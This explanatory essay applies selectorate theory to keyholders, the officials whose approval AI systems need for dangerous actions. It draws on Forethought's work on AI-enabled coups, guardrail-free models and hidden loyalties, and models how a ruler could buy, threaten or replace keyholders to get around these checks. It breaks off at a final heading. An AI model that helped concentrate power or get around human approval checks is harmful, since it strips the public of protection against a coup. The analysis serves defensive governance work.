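# Selectorate theory and the loyalty of AI safeguard keyholders

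## What are AI safeguard keyholders, and why apply selectorate theory to them?

An AI safeguard keyholder is a person whose approval an AI system needs before it may take a certain kind of action. For example, a military AI system might begin a large operation only after four of seven officials agree. Researchers who fear that a small group could use AI to seize a country have proposed such arrangements so that no single person commands the most dangerous systems.

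Selectorate theory is a political science theory about how leaders stay in office. Its premise is that every leader depends on a group of supporters, and its main claim is that the size of that group shapes how the leader governs. A leader who depends on many people does best by governing well, while one who depends on a few can simply pay them. The theory is worth applying to keyholders because there are few of them, which is also a reason to worry about the proposals.

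### Why rulers have needed other people

The ruler in these scenarios is whoever commands the AI systems and wants to keep or extend power: a head of state, another official, or the head of a company. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, begins from the observation that even dictators have until now relied on others: soldiers for military force, civil servants for government, and a broad workforce for the economy. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler cannot proceed. A later Forethought post, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. The post's author thinks this probably prevented something worse. Officials can also obey so slowly that an order has no effect.

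Davidson described the constraint more fully in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. A head of state who wants to dismantle the checks on his power needs many helpers, so he has to find an ideology or a plausible excuse that they can rally behind, and he can rarely grab power openly. Davidson thinks dismantling those checks is especially hard in the United States, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too. Even officers who have taken power by force need the rest of society to cooperate. After one coup in Ghana, Davidson says, discontent became so widespread that the new rulers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

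Advanced AI could remove the need for all this help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, along with robots that can fully replace soldiers. If such systems obeyed one person, he would no longer need people who might refuse to help. He would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. After the coup, he could replace even his closest allies with AI.

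The weakest point in this argument is probably the assumption that governments would deploy systems loyal to one person. The three authors concede that AI will not be slavishly loyal by default and that there will be pressure to make it follow the law, but they expect other pressures to work against this. A head of state can argue that military weapons should obey the commander-in-chief, and in a war or an emergency few people will have time to object. Davidson told AXRP that the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". People outside Forethought share the concern. In *Tearing at the Seams*, Moritz von Knebel argues more generally that modern democracies arose and lasted under unusual conditions, which may not hold as technology changes.

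### The proposals

One response is to make the AI itself refuse. Anthropic takes this approach in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its model Claude should behave. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But someone with access to the model could train this refusal away or keep a version that never had it. Several proposals therefore bring people back into the decision.

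The first place for keyholders is inside AI companies. Developers sometimes keep "guardrail-free" versions of their models, which lack the usual safeguards against harmful requests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar regard senior executives as the most serious threat here, because they may have, or be able to demand, permission to use such a model without oversight. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people's approval for access, logging and monitoring all use, or not training such models at all. They make a similar suggestion for AI systems that do AI research. Some research tasks look the same whether the purpose is a safety test or a plot, and a system could decline these until several people had signed off. Projects that use a lot of computing power could require more signatures, since they carry a greater risk of producing a model with a hidden loyalty that nobody else can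 detect.

The three authors start from the principle that no one person should control too many autonomous weapons, and they see two ways to ensure this. A military could keep its ordinary chain of command and give each lower-ranking officer a small group of weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Or it could let a large group of weapons act as one coordinated force that follows orders only after several people approve them. Larger changes in strategic objectives could then require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. In a shorter version of this rule, the approvers are high-ranking officials.

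Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call their recommendations preliminary and say they have significant uncertainty about which rules would work best. They do not settle how many approvers there should be, who should appoint them, or what should happen to an approver who refuses. The later Forethought post argues for settling such questions soon, because in the United States only a Department of Defense directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. The author wants firmer rules that make it harder to use these weapons against domestic opponents. Candidates include multi-party authorization, a limit on how much autonomous force any one person may command, and "geofencing", which confines a weapon to a permitted area.

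In the newest treatment, *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), Stefan Torges argues that no single illegal order or hacked system can cause a catastrophe in today's armed forces, because the officers and soldiers who would apply the force must in some narrow circumstances judge for themselves. As machines replace them, control can become concentrated at a single point at the top. States with nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem, and Torges borrows from their solutions. Cryptographic checks can ensure that weapons act only on genuine orders. Limits on how much force any one node in the network can reach can keep a failure partial. Requiring more than one party to agree before force is committed can guard against a bad order from the top.

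Torges notes that commanders have good reason to want the first two protections, because these defend their control against outsiders. They often resist requiring a second party's agreement, since that constrains them, and such a requirement typically needs their consent. Keyholder schemes impose this kind of requirement. A ruler who has to consent to having keyholders will presumably also want a say in who they are.

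Each of these schemes has a group of keyholders and an approval threshold, the number of them who must say yes; "4 of 7" means that any four of the seven suffice. Keyholders can veto an action by withholding approval. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards on the way to seizing power. They hope, in part, that other powerful people would lose by the removal and would band together to prevent it. Whether they would depends on what they stand to gain from the leader and what they risk by opposing him, which is the subject of selectorate theory.

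### Selectorate theory in plain words

Political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith, all at American universities, developed selectorate theory. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) is an early full statement of it, and the book *The Logic of Political Survival* followed in 2003. The book starts from the puzzle that leaders who bring peace and prosperity often lose office, while others who preside over corruption and war stay in power.

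The explanation depends on two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and could become one of the leader's essential supporters, and S is its size. The winning coalition is the set of supporters a leader must keep to stay in office, and W is the number needed. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is as many voters as the electoral rules require. Teaching slides from the University of Chicago (2023) give the equivalents for two other systems. Under one-party rule, the selectorate is the party members and the winning coalition is the central committee. In a monarchy, the selectorate is the nobles and clergy, and the winning coalition is a critical group of barons and bishops who keep the king on his throne.

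A leader can reward supporters with public or private goods. Public goods, such as security or the rule of law, benefit everyone, whether or not they back the leader. Private goods, such as money, posts and immunity from the law, go only to chosen supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why the size of the coalition determines which kind the leader uses, and their figures can be applied to an imaginary tennis club.

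Suppose the club has 300 members and its chair has $1,000 to spend. If she spends it all on the courts, every member gets an improvement worth $20 to them. If she needs only 10 backers to keep her position, she can instead offer each of them up to $100 in favours, such as free coaching or the contract to run the bar, and they will prefer the favours to better courts. If she needs 100 backers, she can offer each only $10, and they will prefer the courts. At 50 backers, the favours are worth $20 each, the same as the courts. A chair who is equally selfish in every case will therefore spend the money differently depending on how many backers she needs.

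The challenger is a rival who bids for the support of the current leader's coalition. To unseat a chair who needs 10 backers, he must draw away enough of them to leave her short and gather 10 supporters of his own. In a talk at Harvard, published as Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that rivals make the largest offer they can but cannot credibly promise anyone a place in the coalition afterwards. Once he is chair, the rival needs only 10 of the 300 members, and he may find 10 whom he likes better. Backers who foresee this will stay with the old chair even when she gives them less than the rival offers. The theory calls this tendency the loyalty norm, and it is stronger when the winning coalition is small compared with the selectorate. The chair can therefore give her backers just enough to keep them from defecting and do as she likes with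 the rest.

Bueno de Mesquita told the same audience that the theory covers all organisations, including corporations, where the shareholders vote. That matters for AI because the ruler may run a company. He also said that leaders would always prefer a smaller winning coalition, although a threat such as a mass uprising can give them reason to enlarge it. In these terms, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a technology that lets a ruler shrink the coalition drastically, in the extreme case to nobody. Keyholder rules are meant to put a few people back into the coalition.

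That reading is an inference from selectorate theory, which was developed to explain how political leaders stay in power. No known study has tested the theory on people who hold a check over AI systems. Still, it suggests two things to ask of any keyholder scheme.

A small group of keyholders may be cheap to buy. In the tennis club, 10 backers were cheap to buy but 100 were not, and a panel of seven officials is smaller still. A ruler who controlled a state or a leading AI company would have far more than $1,000 to share among them, and could offer high office or legal immunity as easily as cash.

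A veto may not be enough to make the ruler earn keyholders' support. Members of a winning coalition can demand rewards for their support because the leader falls without them. Keyholders can block an action, but their veto gives them no power to remove the ruler, who may be able to give up the action, carry it out another way, or replace the keyholders.

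## How does the ratio of coalition to selectorate set the price of loyalty?

The cost of buying a small panel of keyholders depends on more than its size. The price of loyalty is the least a leader can pay her supporters without losing them to a challenger. It depends on how many supporters she needs (W), how many people could take their places (S), how much money she controls, and how much her supporters care about the future. A simplified version of the model that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published in 2002 relates these quantities in a single line of algebra.

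### How the model works

The model is a game that repeats without end. Each round, which we can think of as a year, has a budget R and four steps:

1. The leader names her coalition and proposes how to spend the budget. She can buy both public and private goods, and she divides the private goods equally among her coalition. She keeps whatever she does not spend.
2. The challenger, who knows her offer, names a coalition of his own and proposes how he would spend the same budget.
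3. All members of the selectorate choose between the two at the same moment.
4. The winner carries out his or her proposal and faces a new challenger in the next round. The loser leaves the game for good.

The leader falls only if fewer than W members of her coalition choose her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him. Similarly, some parliaments can dismiss a government only by agreeing on its successor.

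A challenger who loses gets nothing, so he is willing to offer the whole budget. If the leader has exactly W supporters, he needs to win over only one of them, because losing one leaves her short and he can fill the rest of his coalition with outsiders, who get no private goods from her. He therefore bids for the supporter least attached to her. The leader has to make that person at least as well off as the challenger's best offer would. Since she pays all her supporters equally, she then keeps the others too.

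The leader can always afford this, so in the model she never loses office, though real leaders do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues speculate that the unspent money serves as a reserve, which a leader can use to reward loyal supporters in a crisis. If so, a low price of loyalty helps her in two ways, because her supporters are hard to lure away and she has more to spend when something goes wrong.

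### Why a defector cannot count on a lasting place

As in the tennis club, the challenger can promise a large payment now but not a lasting place in the coalition. Once in office, he will have the same reasons as his predecessor to pay supporters as little as he can, and he will choose which W people to keep.

His choice depends on affinity, the model's term for a personal attachment between a leader and a supporter that is unrelated to money or policy. It can come from friendship or shared beliefs. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) adds ethnic ties, home towns and old school connections. Leaders prefer supporters with high affinity because rivals have more trouble luring them away.

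People know how they stand with the current leader, but they learn how they stand with a challenger only after he takes office, when he replaces supporters he likes less with people he prefers. Until then, he is equally likely to rank the S candidates in any order, so a defector has a W/S chance of being among the W he keeps in his coalition. If he needs 5 supporters and 50 people could serve, that chance is one in ten. Having helped him take power does not improve a defector's chance. Most defectors will therefore receive one large payment and no later ones.

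New leaders sometimes turn on the people who helped them. Melnick and colleagues cite Kim Jong Un, who ousted his uncle about a year after consolidating his hold on North Korea, although the uncle had been instrumental in bringing him to power. Of the 21 ministers in Fidel Castro's first cabinet, two were gone by the end of 1959, and four more lost their posts in 1960. In the 2002 model, the new leader learns all his affinities as soon as he takes office, whereas in the 2026 paper he learns them gradually, which is closer to what happened in Cuba.

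Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give affinity almost no value in their 2002 calculations, so that supporters choose according to what each side offers. Affinity then matters mainly for deciding whom a new leader keeps. They also find that when affinity is very large, a leader can hold her coalition without paying it anything. This second case may matter more for keyholder schemes, because a ruler who could fill the panel with devoted friends would not need to buy their loyalty.

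### The formula

The full model has no simple formula for the price, because supporters value both public and private goods and value each extra unit less than the last. A simple formula exists if the leader offers only private goods, supporters value each extra dollar as much as the last, affinity is negligible, and W is no more than (S + 1)/2, or about half of the selectorate. If W is higher, the leader does better by stopping the challenger from assembling a coalition, which changes the calculation.

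The discount factor δ measures how much a reward next year is worth compared with the same reward now. If δ is 0.9, a supporter values $1 next year as much as 90 cents today. A payment of $1 every year forever, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If the payments start next year, they are worth δ/(1 − δ).

Let m be the total that the leader spends on her coalition each year. A supporter who stays loyal gets an equal share of m every year, which is worth

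(m/W) × 1/(1 − δ).

A supporter who defects gets an equal share of the whole budget this year. From next year on, he has a W/S chance of a place in the new leader's coalition, where he would again receive m/W a year. Defecting is therefore worth

R/W + (W/S) × (m/W) × δ/(1 − δ).

The leader pays just enough to make the two equal. Multiplying both by W(1 − δ) gives m = (1 − δ)R + δ(W/S)m, and solving for m gives

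**m = (1 − δ)R / (1 − δW/S).**

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, make the same comparison with public goods included. In both versions, the leader has an advantage because her supporters are sure of their places and the challenger's are not. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, objects that this certainty is an assumption rather than a fact about dictatorships, since many autocrats purge their inner circles.

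To apply the formula to keyholders, suppose they are the ruler's winning coalition, although a veto alone may not make them one. The selectorate is everyone who could serve as a keyholder, including the current ones. In this example, the ruler controls $100 million a year and δ is 0.9, both figures invented for illustration.

| Keyholders needed (W) | People who could serve (S) | Total cost per year | Each keyholder gets | Ruler keeps |
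|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | $20.00 million | $4.00 million | $80.00 million |
| 5 | 20 | $12.90 million | $2.58 million | $87.10 million |
| 5 | 50 | $10.99 million | $2.20 million | $89.01 million |
| 5 | 500 | $10.09 million | $2.02 million | $89.91 million |
| 250 | 500 | $18.18 million | $0.07 million | $81.82 million |

With a pool of 9, a loyal keyholder receives $4 million a year, which is worth $40 million over time. A challenger could offer $20 million immediately, a fifth of the budget, plus a five-in-nine chance of $4 million a year from the next year on. That chance is worth another $20 million, so the keyholder gains nothing by defecting. With a pool of 500, the challenger can still offer $20 million immediately, but the chance of a lasting place is one in a hundred and is worth only about $180,000. The ruler can therefore pay each keyholder about half as much.

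### Small pools make keyholders more expensive

In selectorate theory, keyholders are cheap to buy when the ruler needs few of them and many people could serve. In the table, five keyholders cost almost twice as much when they come from a pool of 9 as when they come from a pool of 500. If only nine people can serve, each keyholder has a good chance of keeping a place under a new ruler, so the current ruler has to pay more to keep them loyal.

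Opening the post to any of 500 senior officers, rather than restricting it to nine judges, weakens each keyholder's bargaining position. A scheme's designers could easily miss this, because the larger pool looks fairer and may have other advantages. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make a similar point about states. They argue that autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections suits leaders best. Almost anyone is then eligible to join the small winning coalition, so its members know how easily a new leader could do without them.

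The total cost depends on W and S only through their ratio. Needing 5 keyholders from a pool of 10 would cost $18.18 million, the same as needing 250 from a pool of 500, but each keyholder would receive $3.64 million in the small group and about $73,000 in the large one. The totals are equal because the formula assumes that supporters care only about their rewards. An official who feared prison or had moral objections might refuse $73,000 but accept $3.64 million.

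Most of the savings from a larger pool come early. Going from 9 candidates to 20 cuts the ruler's cost by $7.10 million, and going from 20 to 50 cuts it by another $1.91 million. The next 450 candidates save only $0.90 million. The cost never falls below (1 − δ)R, which is $10 million here, because the challenger can always offer each defector $20 million for one year. With a discount factor of 0.9, $20 million today is worth as much as $2 million every year for ever, so the ruler must pay each of the five keyholders at least $2 million a year.

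This minimum depends on defectors being sure of their first payment. The University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes a one-round game in which a new leader chooses his coalition before paying anyone, so a defector may get no private goods. If the incumbent offers only private goods, she spends (W/S)R. With five supporters and a budget of $100 million, she spends $55.56 million if the pool is 9, $10 million if it is 50, and $1 million if it is 500.

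The better version for AI keyholders would depend on the rival. A billionaire or a foreign government could pay a keyholder in advance, so the minimum would apply. A plotter inside the government might be able to promise only posts and pardons after he won. Keyholders would have to trust him to deliver them, so the current ruler could keep their loyalty for much less.

Even with the minimum in place, the ruler in the example keeps at least $80 million of the $100 million. For any coalition of up to half the selectorate, the formula gives a price less than twice the minimum, so narrowing the pool has a limited effect. A ruler who needs nobody pays nothing for loyalty, and Forethought fears that advanced AI could bring this about.

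### Money and patience

The price of loyalty rises in proportion to the budget. A ruler with $1 billion a year would have to pay five keyholders from a pool of 50 about $110 million, ten times as much as before. The keyholders do nothing more for the money, but whoever unseats the ruler would control the same $1 billion and could offer it to them. Keyholders would therefore be cheaper if a rival could not take over everything the ruler has, for instance because the most valuable AI systems obeyed only the current ruler.

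Patience has a larger effect than the size of the pool. The calculations below again use a budget of $100 million, with five keyholders from a pool of 50:

| Discount factor (δ) | Total cost per year | Each keyholder gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 million | $20.00 million |
| 0.5 | $52.63 million | $10.53 million |
| 0.9 | $10.99 million | $2.20 million |
| 0.99 | $1.11 million | $0.22 million |

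At a discount factor of zero, supporters care only about this year, and the ruler has to match the challenger's offer in full. The more they care about later years, the more they value a secure place over a single large payment, and the less the ruler has to give them now. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that "patience is not a virtue". They note that much of the research on cooperation reaches the opposite conclusion, since people who value the future usually have more reason to cooperate. Patience makes supporters cooperate here too, but with the leader, who can take advantage of it.

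A keyholder's discount factor would presumably depend on circumstances as well as temperament. An official who expects to retire next year has little reason to value future rewards that depend on holding the post. By the model's logic, she would need a larger reward to stay loyal than a colleague with twenty years left.

This is the price of keeping a keyholder from defecting to a rival who is bidding for her support, not the price of a single corrupt act. If nobody else is bidding, an impatient official may be easy to bribe, because she wants money now and cares little about what happens later. The model does not cover that case, since it assumes a challenger with a full budget in every round.

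### How large a coalition supporters want

Leaders want to depend on few supporters and to choose them from a large selectorate. People outside the coalition want the opposite, because they receive only public goods, and a leader provides more of these when she needs many supporters and their loyalty is weak. Supporters also want a small selectorate, because the leader has to give them more when fewer people could replace them.

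Supporters have mixed interests in the size of the coalition. A larger coalition splits the private goods among more people, but it also improves each supporter's chance of a place under a new leader, which forces the current leader to spend more. With a selectorate of 500, the simple formula gives each supporter $2.02 million if the ruler needs 5 supporters, about $220,000 if the ruler needs 50, and about $73,000 if the ruler needs 250. The individual payment is lowest when the coalition size W equals S/(2δ), where S is the size of the selectorate. Since δ cannot exceed 1, that point is never below half of the selectorate, so each increase up to half leaves supporters worse off.

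Public goods change this because they do not shrink when more people enjoy them. In a numerical example by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, supporters' welfare falls sharply until the coalition has 377 members and then slowly rises. Beyond that size, the private rewards are already so small that sharing them more widely takes little from each supporter. The leader also has to spend more to stay in office, and more of that spending goes to public goods. In his Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita compared the curve to the Nike logo. Members of a
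 large coalition did as well as those of a tiny one only when the coalition was quite large.

The 2002 paper uses this curve to explain how a king and his court can come to disagree about the court's size. While the court is small, both want to keep it small, the king because it saves him money and the courtiers because newcomers would reduce their shares. If the court grows beyond the turning point for some other reason, the king still wants a small court, but the courtiers begin to prefer further growth because it makes him work harder for them.

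A panel of AI keyholders would probably be on the steep part of the curve. If its members received valuable private rewards, they would have a reason to side with the ruler against any proposal to require more approvals. They would also have a reason to resist the ruler's efforts to make more people eligible for the panel, because a wider pool would let the ruler keep their loyalty with smaller rewards. This inference from the theory assumes that the keyholders are already taking the ruler's favours, and honest keyholders might welcome more colleagues.

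Supporters in a small coalition would help the leader make it smaller still if they were sure of keeping their places. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that they usually cannot be sure, because a leader who plans a purge has an incentive to tell each of them that he is a favourite. Suppose the ruler in the example needs five keyholders from a pool of 50 and proposes to manage with four. Each survivor's pay would rise from $2.20 million to $2.69 million, but the ruler would spend less in total, so a keyholder with a four-in-five chance of surviving would expect only $2.16 million, slightly less than before. Supporters who saw the purge coming would therefore do better to defect, and a leader who wants to remove some of them has to do it before they find out.

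## Does being easy to replace make a keyholder cheaper?

A keyholder may lose her place because a new ruler prefers someone else or because the current ruler dismisses her. Popular accounts of selectorate theory tend to treat these dangers as one. The first lowers the payment needed to keep her loyal, as the basic formula shows. The second can raise or lower that payment, depending on whether the ruler dismisses people on a whim or for refusing him.

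In a Big Think video about *The Dictator's Handbook*, his popular book with Alastair Smith, Bueno de Mesquita advises leaders to draw their inner circle from the largest possible pool, so that insiders know they are "easily replaced" if they back a rival or disobey. *Why Bad Behavior is Almost Always Good Politics*, Farnam Street's summary of the book, also recommends having many people "waiting in the wings". In both versions, it is the leader who threatens to replace insiders.

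In the formal model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a loyal supporter keeps his place as long as the current leader rules. A large pool of possible replacements worries him only because a new leader might choose one of them instead.

### Arbitrary dismissal raises the price

Zeilberger also considers the case where the current leader's preferences can change. A supporter then knows no more about his future under her than under a rival, so he discounts both offers equally and the leader loses her advantage. She has to match the rival's full offer and keeps nothing for herself.

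Zeilberger treats this case and the original model as two extremes, with most real regimes somewhere between them. Ethiopia's ruling council in the 1970s, the Derg, was close to the uncertain extreme. By the end of the decade, its factional struggles had eliminated nearly all of its chief founders. In China, by contrast, Hu Jintao left the Communist Party largely intact during his decade in power. A sitting leader always keeps some advantage, because supporters have learned something about how she treats them from her time in office.

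A small change to the basic formula covers the ground between the extremes. The change is an illustration, not a published result. Let ρ be the chance that a loyal supporter holds a place in any given later year. As before, R is the yearly budget, m is the total the leader spends on her coalition, and δ is the discount factor. Staying loyal is now worth

(m/W) × [1 + ρδ/(1 − δ)].

Defecting is worth the same as before: a share of the rival's whole budget this year, then a W/S chance of a place in each later year. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

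**m = R / [1 + (δ/(1 − δ))(ρ − W/S)].**

If ρ is 1, this reduces to the basic formula. If ρ equals W/S, the price is the whole budget, as in Zeilberger's equal case. The figures below are for five keyholders from a pool of 500, with a budget of $100 million and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Chance of a place in each later year (ρ) | Total cost per year | Each keyholder gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.1 million | $2.0 million |
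| 0.5 | $18.5 million | $3.7 million |
| 0.1 | $55.2 million | $11.0 million |
| 0.01 | $100.0 million | $20.0 million |

The price of loyalty depends on how much better a keyholder's prospects are under the current ruler than under the next one. A large pool therefore saves the ruler money only if he leaves his keyholders in place. If he picked five keyholders at random every year, loyalty would cost him the full $100 million whether 9 people could serve or 500. If their prospects were worse under him than under a rival, he could not afford them at all. Zeilberger mentions Hosni Mubarak, whose supporters in Egypt decided in less than a month that they were safer without him. The military then backed his removal in February 2011.

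The formula assumes that places are redrawn each year, so a keyholder who loses her place might get it back. If dismissal were permanent, even a 10% chance of it each year would raise the total cost in this example from $10.1 million to about $19 million.

Zeilberger draws the odd conclusion from the higher price that members of an inner circle may have reason to permit purges, or even destabilise their own ranks, because those who survive receive more. In the table, a keyholder with even odds of keeping her place gets $3.7 million a year while she serves, compared with $2.0 million if her place is secure. But staying loyal is worth about $20 million to her over time in both cases, because the ruler is matching the same rival's offer. The extra money goes to whoever fills the vacant places. She would gain from a purge only if she had reason to think she would survive it.

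Historical evidence is mixed on whether rulers who can dismiss supporters at whim must give them more to keep them loyal. Zeilberger observes that regimes prone to purges were riddled with corruption, which fits the prediction of larger private rewards. The model also predicts more public goods, which is hard to reconcile with Stalin's Soviet Union or Idi Amin's Uganda. One explanation Zeilberger offers is that such rulers had weakened potential challengers so much that supporters had little chance of a better offer from anyone else. Keyholders' rewards, too, would rise only if a rival could bid for their support. A ruler whose AI systems could find and stop every rival might dismiss keyholders at whim without increasing the rewards of those who remain.

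Rulers may also have good reasons to purge despite the cost. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2017) includes purges among the moves that can help a leader survive coups and uprisings. In the model by Melnick and colleagues, dismissals become rarer as a new leader learns whom she can trust. Suppose she trusts half her coalition and each year identifies 30% of the members she does not trust. By their formula, a member's risk of dismissal is 15% at the end of the first year, about 4% five years later, and under 1% after ten. The model predicts that spending on loyalty falls as members' positions become safer. In their cross-country data, the total benefits leaders provide fall with time in office, although the size of the coalition has a larger effect. On this account, a panel of keyholders would be most expensive just after a new ruler arrived.

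### Dismissal for refusing lowers it

So far, a keyholder's conduct has not affected whether the current ruler keeps her. Suppose instead that he keeps everyone who approves his requests and dismisses anyone who refuses. The prospect of dismissal then discourages her from refusing, and he does not have to pay for that deterrent.

An official's post might be worth $150,000 a year more to her than the best job she could get elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing it from next year onwards costs her $1.35 million in present value. If she would otherwise have demanded $1 million to approve something she thought wrong, the threat of dismissal is enough to get her approval. The ruler pays nothing extra, because the state was already paying her salary.

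Arbitrary dismissals would weaken this threat. If the same official had only a 50% chance of holding her post in later years even when she obeyed, refusing would cost her $675,000, and the ruler would have to offer her another $325,000 to win her approval. The ruler's power to dismiss is therefore most useful to him when keyholders can rely on obedience to protect them.

Purges that ignored conduct altogether would give a keyholder no reason to obey. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on authoritarian government, reports a result that seems to point the other way, the economist Roger Myerson's finding that randomised purges give an autocrat's supporters the best incentives. But Myerson combines the purges with rewards for service, so a supporter still has something to gain by serving well.

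Some officials will refuse whatever the consequences. The ruler can then try to replace them, and whether this works depends on timing. If a refusal is immediate and final, dismissing the official may frighten her successors but cannot supply the missing approval. If the ruler can seat a replacement before she refuses, her integrity no longer protects anyone, and the ruler only has to offer what the most willing person in the pool of replacements would accept.

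A large pool is very useful to a ruler who can do this. Suppose each of 200 eligible people independently has a 2% chance of being willing to approve an unlawful operation. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. With a pool of nine, it is only 17%. Replacing several people is harder. The chance of finding at least four willing people among the 200 is about 57%.

These figures assume that the ruler can identify the willing candidates and that each candidate's willingness is independent of the others'. Officers who trained together may share a strong norm against such orders, in which case a pool of 200 could contain nobody who would approve. Asking candidates is also dangerous, since any of them might expose the plan. But a ruler who controls appointments may not need to ask, because he can already learn a good deal about who would comply from candidates' careers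 and public statements.

### Where a keyholder could go next

The threat of dismissal is weaker against someone with good alternatives. If the official in the example could earn as much elsewhere, losing the post would cost her no money. Good alternatives also make loyalty more expensive when a rival is bidding, because a defector can fall back on them if the new ruler later drops her. If five keyholders are drawn from a pool of 500 and their places are secure under the current ruler, an outside job worth $1 million a year raises the payment each one needs to stay loyal from $2.0 million to $2.9 million.

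Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, uses a formal model to explain why dictators sometimes prefer incompetent subordinates. A subordinate's loyalty affects the dictator's chance of survival, and an unemployed subordinate may find a post under the next dictator. Zakharov shows that less competent subordinates are more loyal. Dictators who care about economic performance hire more competent people and lose power sooner as a result.

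Competence can also make betrayal less risky. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dictator relies on a lieutenant to judge whether a challenge is serious. Suppose half of all challenges are too weak to succeed, and backing a failed one costs the lieutenant $10 million. If he cannot tell weak challenges from strong ones, he will not switch sides for less than $10 million. If he can recognise four out of five weak challenges, $2 million is enough, because he rarely backs one that fails.

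Some of the evidence comes from China. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Bai and Zhou, who found that the Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite and replaced them with mediocre people. The political scientist Victor Shih calls the people Mao appointed in his last years a "coalition of the weak".

A ruler who can choose the keyholders would have similar reasons to prefer people with few prospects elsewhere. A retired judge with an independent reputation would probably be harder to threaten than a career official who depends on the ruler for her next promotion. But the models do not imply that able keyholders would be better at resisting a coup, because disloyalty in these models means helping a rival take power, and the rival might have worse plans than the ruler.

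### Legal protection from dismissal

Many officials have legal tenure, so their superiors can dismiss them only for specified reasons such as misconduct. If the law is upheld, a ruler can neither punish a tenured keyholder for refusing nor replace her with someone more willing.

Tenure would also weaken the loyalty norm if it bound every ruler. A keyholder who defected would keep her post under the new ruler, so she would no longer fear exclusion. In the formula, her chance of a place after defecting would rise from W/S to 1, the same as if she stayed, and the ruler would have to match the rival's full $100 million. The same protection would also leave her free to accept the rival's money.

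In the United States, the law now gives much less protection than it did. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that polices business practices. The five commissioners who run it serve seven-year terms, and the statute let the President remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

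On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for the President and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld the commissioners' protection. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be able to fire at will the subordinates who exercise it for him. The commission exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissent argued that the historical record was far less settled than the majority claimed and that the ruling would cause "chaos" in the lower courts and agencies.

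Under this ruling, a statute that stopped the President from dismissing officials who approve military AI operations would probably be hard to defend, because those officials would help direct armed force on his behalf. A law that required their consent might also conflict with the Court's account of history. Almost every early American state had a governor who could act only with the consent of a council, and the Court says the framers of the Constitution had seen the flaws of this model and rejected it. A law that barred the President from using certain weapons until four of seven officials agreed would look much like a governor's council. The case was about dismissal, not consent, so it does not settle whether such a law would be valid.

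The Court did not decide whether judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court can keep their protection from removal. It also did not directly address "inferior officers", who are supervised by another official below the President. The Court had twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of certain inferior officers appointed by department heads, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may put those decisions in doubt. The ruling does not apply to keyholders inside private companies, whose job security depends on contracts and on boards that the chief executive may have helped to choose.

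In a separate case on the same day, the Court upheld the protection of governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, by five votes to four (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). The President had tried to fire one governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. She stays in office while the litigation continues because the administration had not given her a chance to answer the allegations (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The Court relied on a distinct tradition of central banking that goes back to the first Banks of the United States, and a new panel of AI keyholders would have no comparable history.

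Congress can still slow replacement. The Congressional Research Service notes that it can require the Senate to confirm new appointees and can forbid an agency to act without a minimum number of members present. If these rules applied to keyholders, the President could dismiss one who refused, but he might then have too few left to approve anything until the Senate confirmed a successor. The delay would protect the public only if the AI systems treated a missing approval as a refusal and the law did not let the President fill the seat temporarily. It would also hold up lawful operations, a serious problem for a military that may need to act within hours.

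## Does a veto over AI actions make its holder a supporter the ruler must keep?

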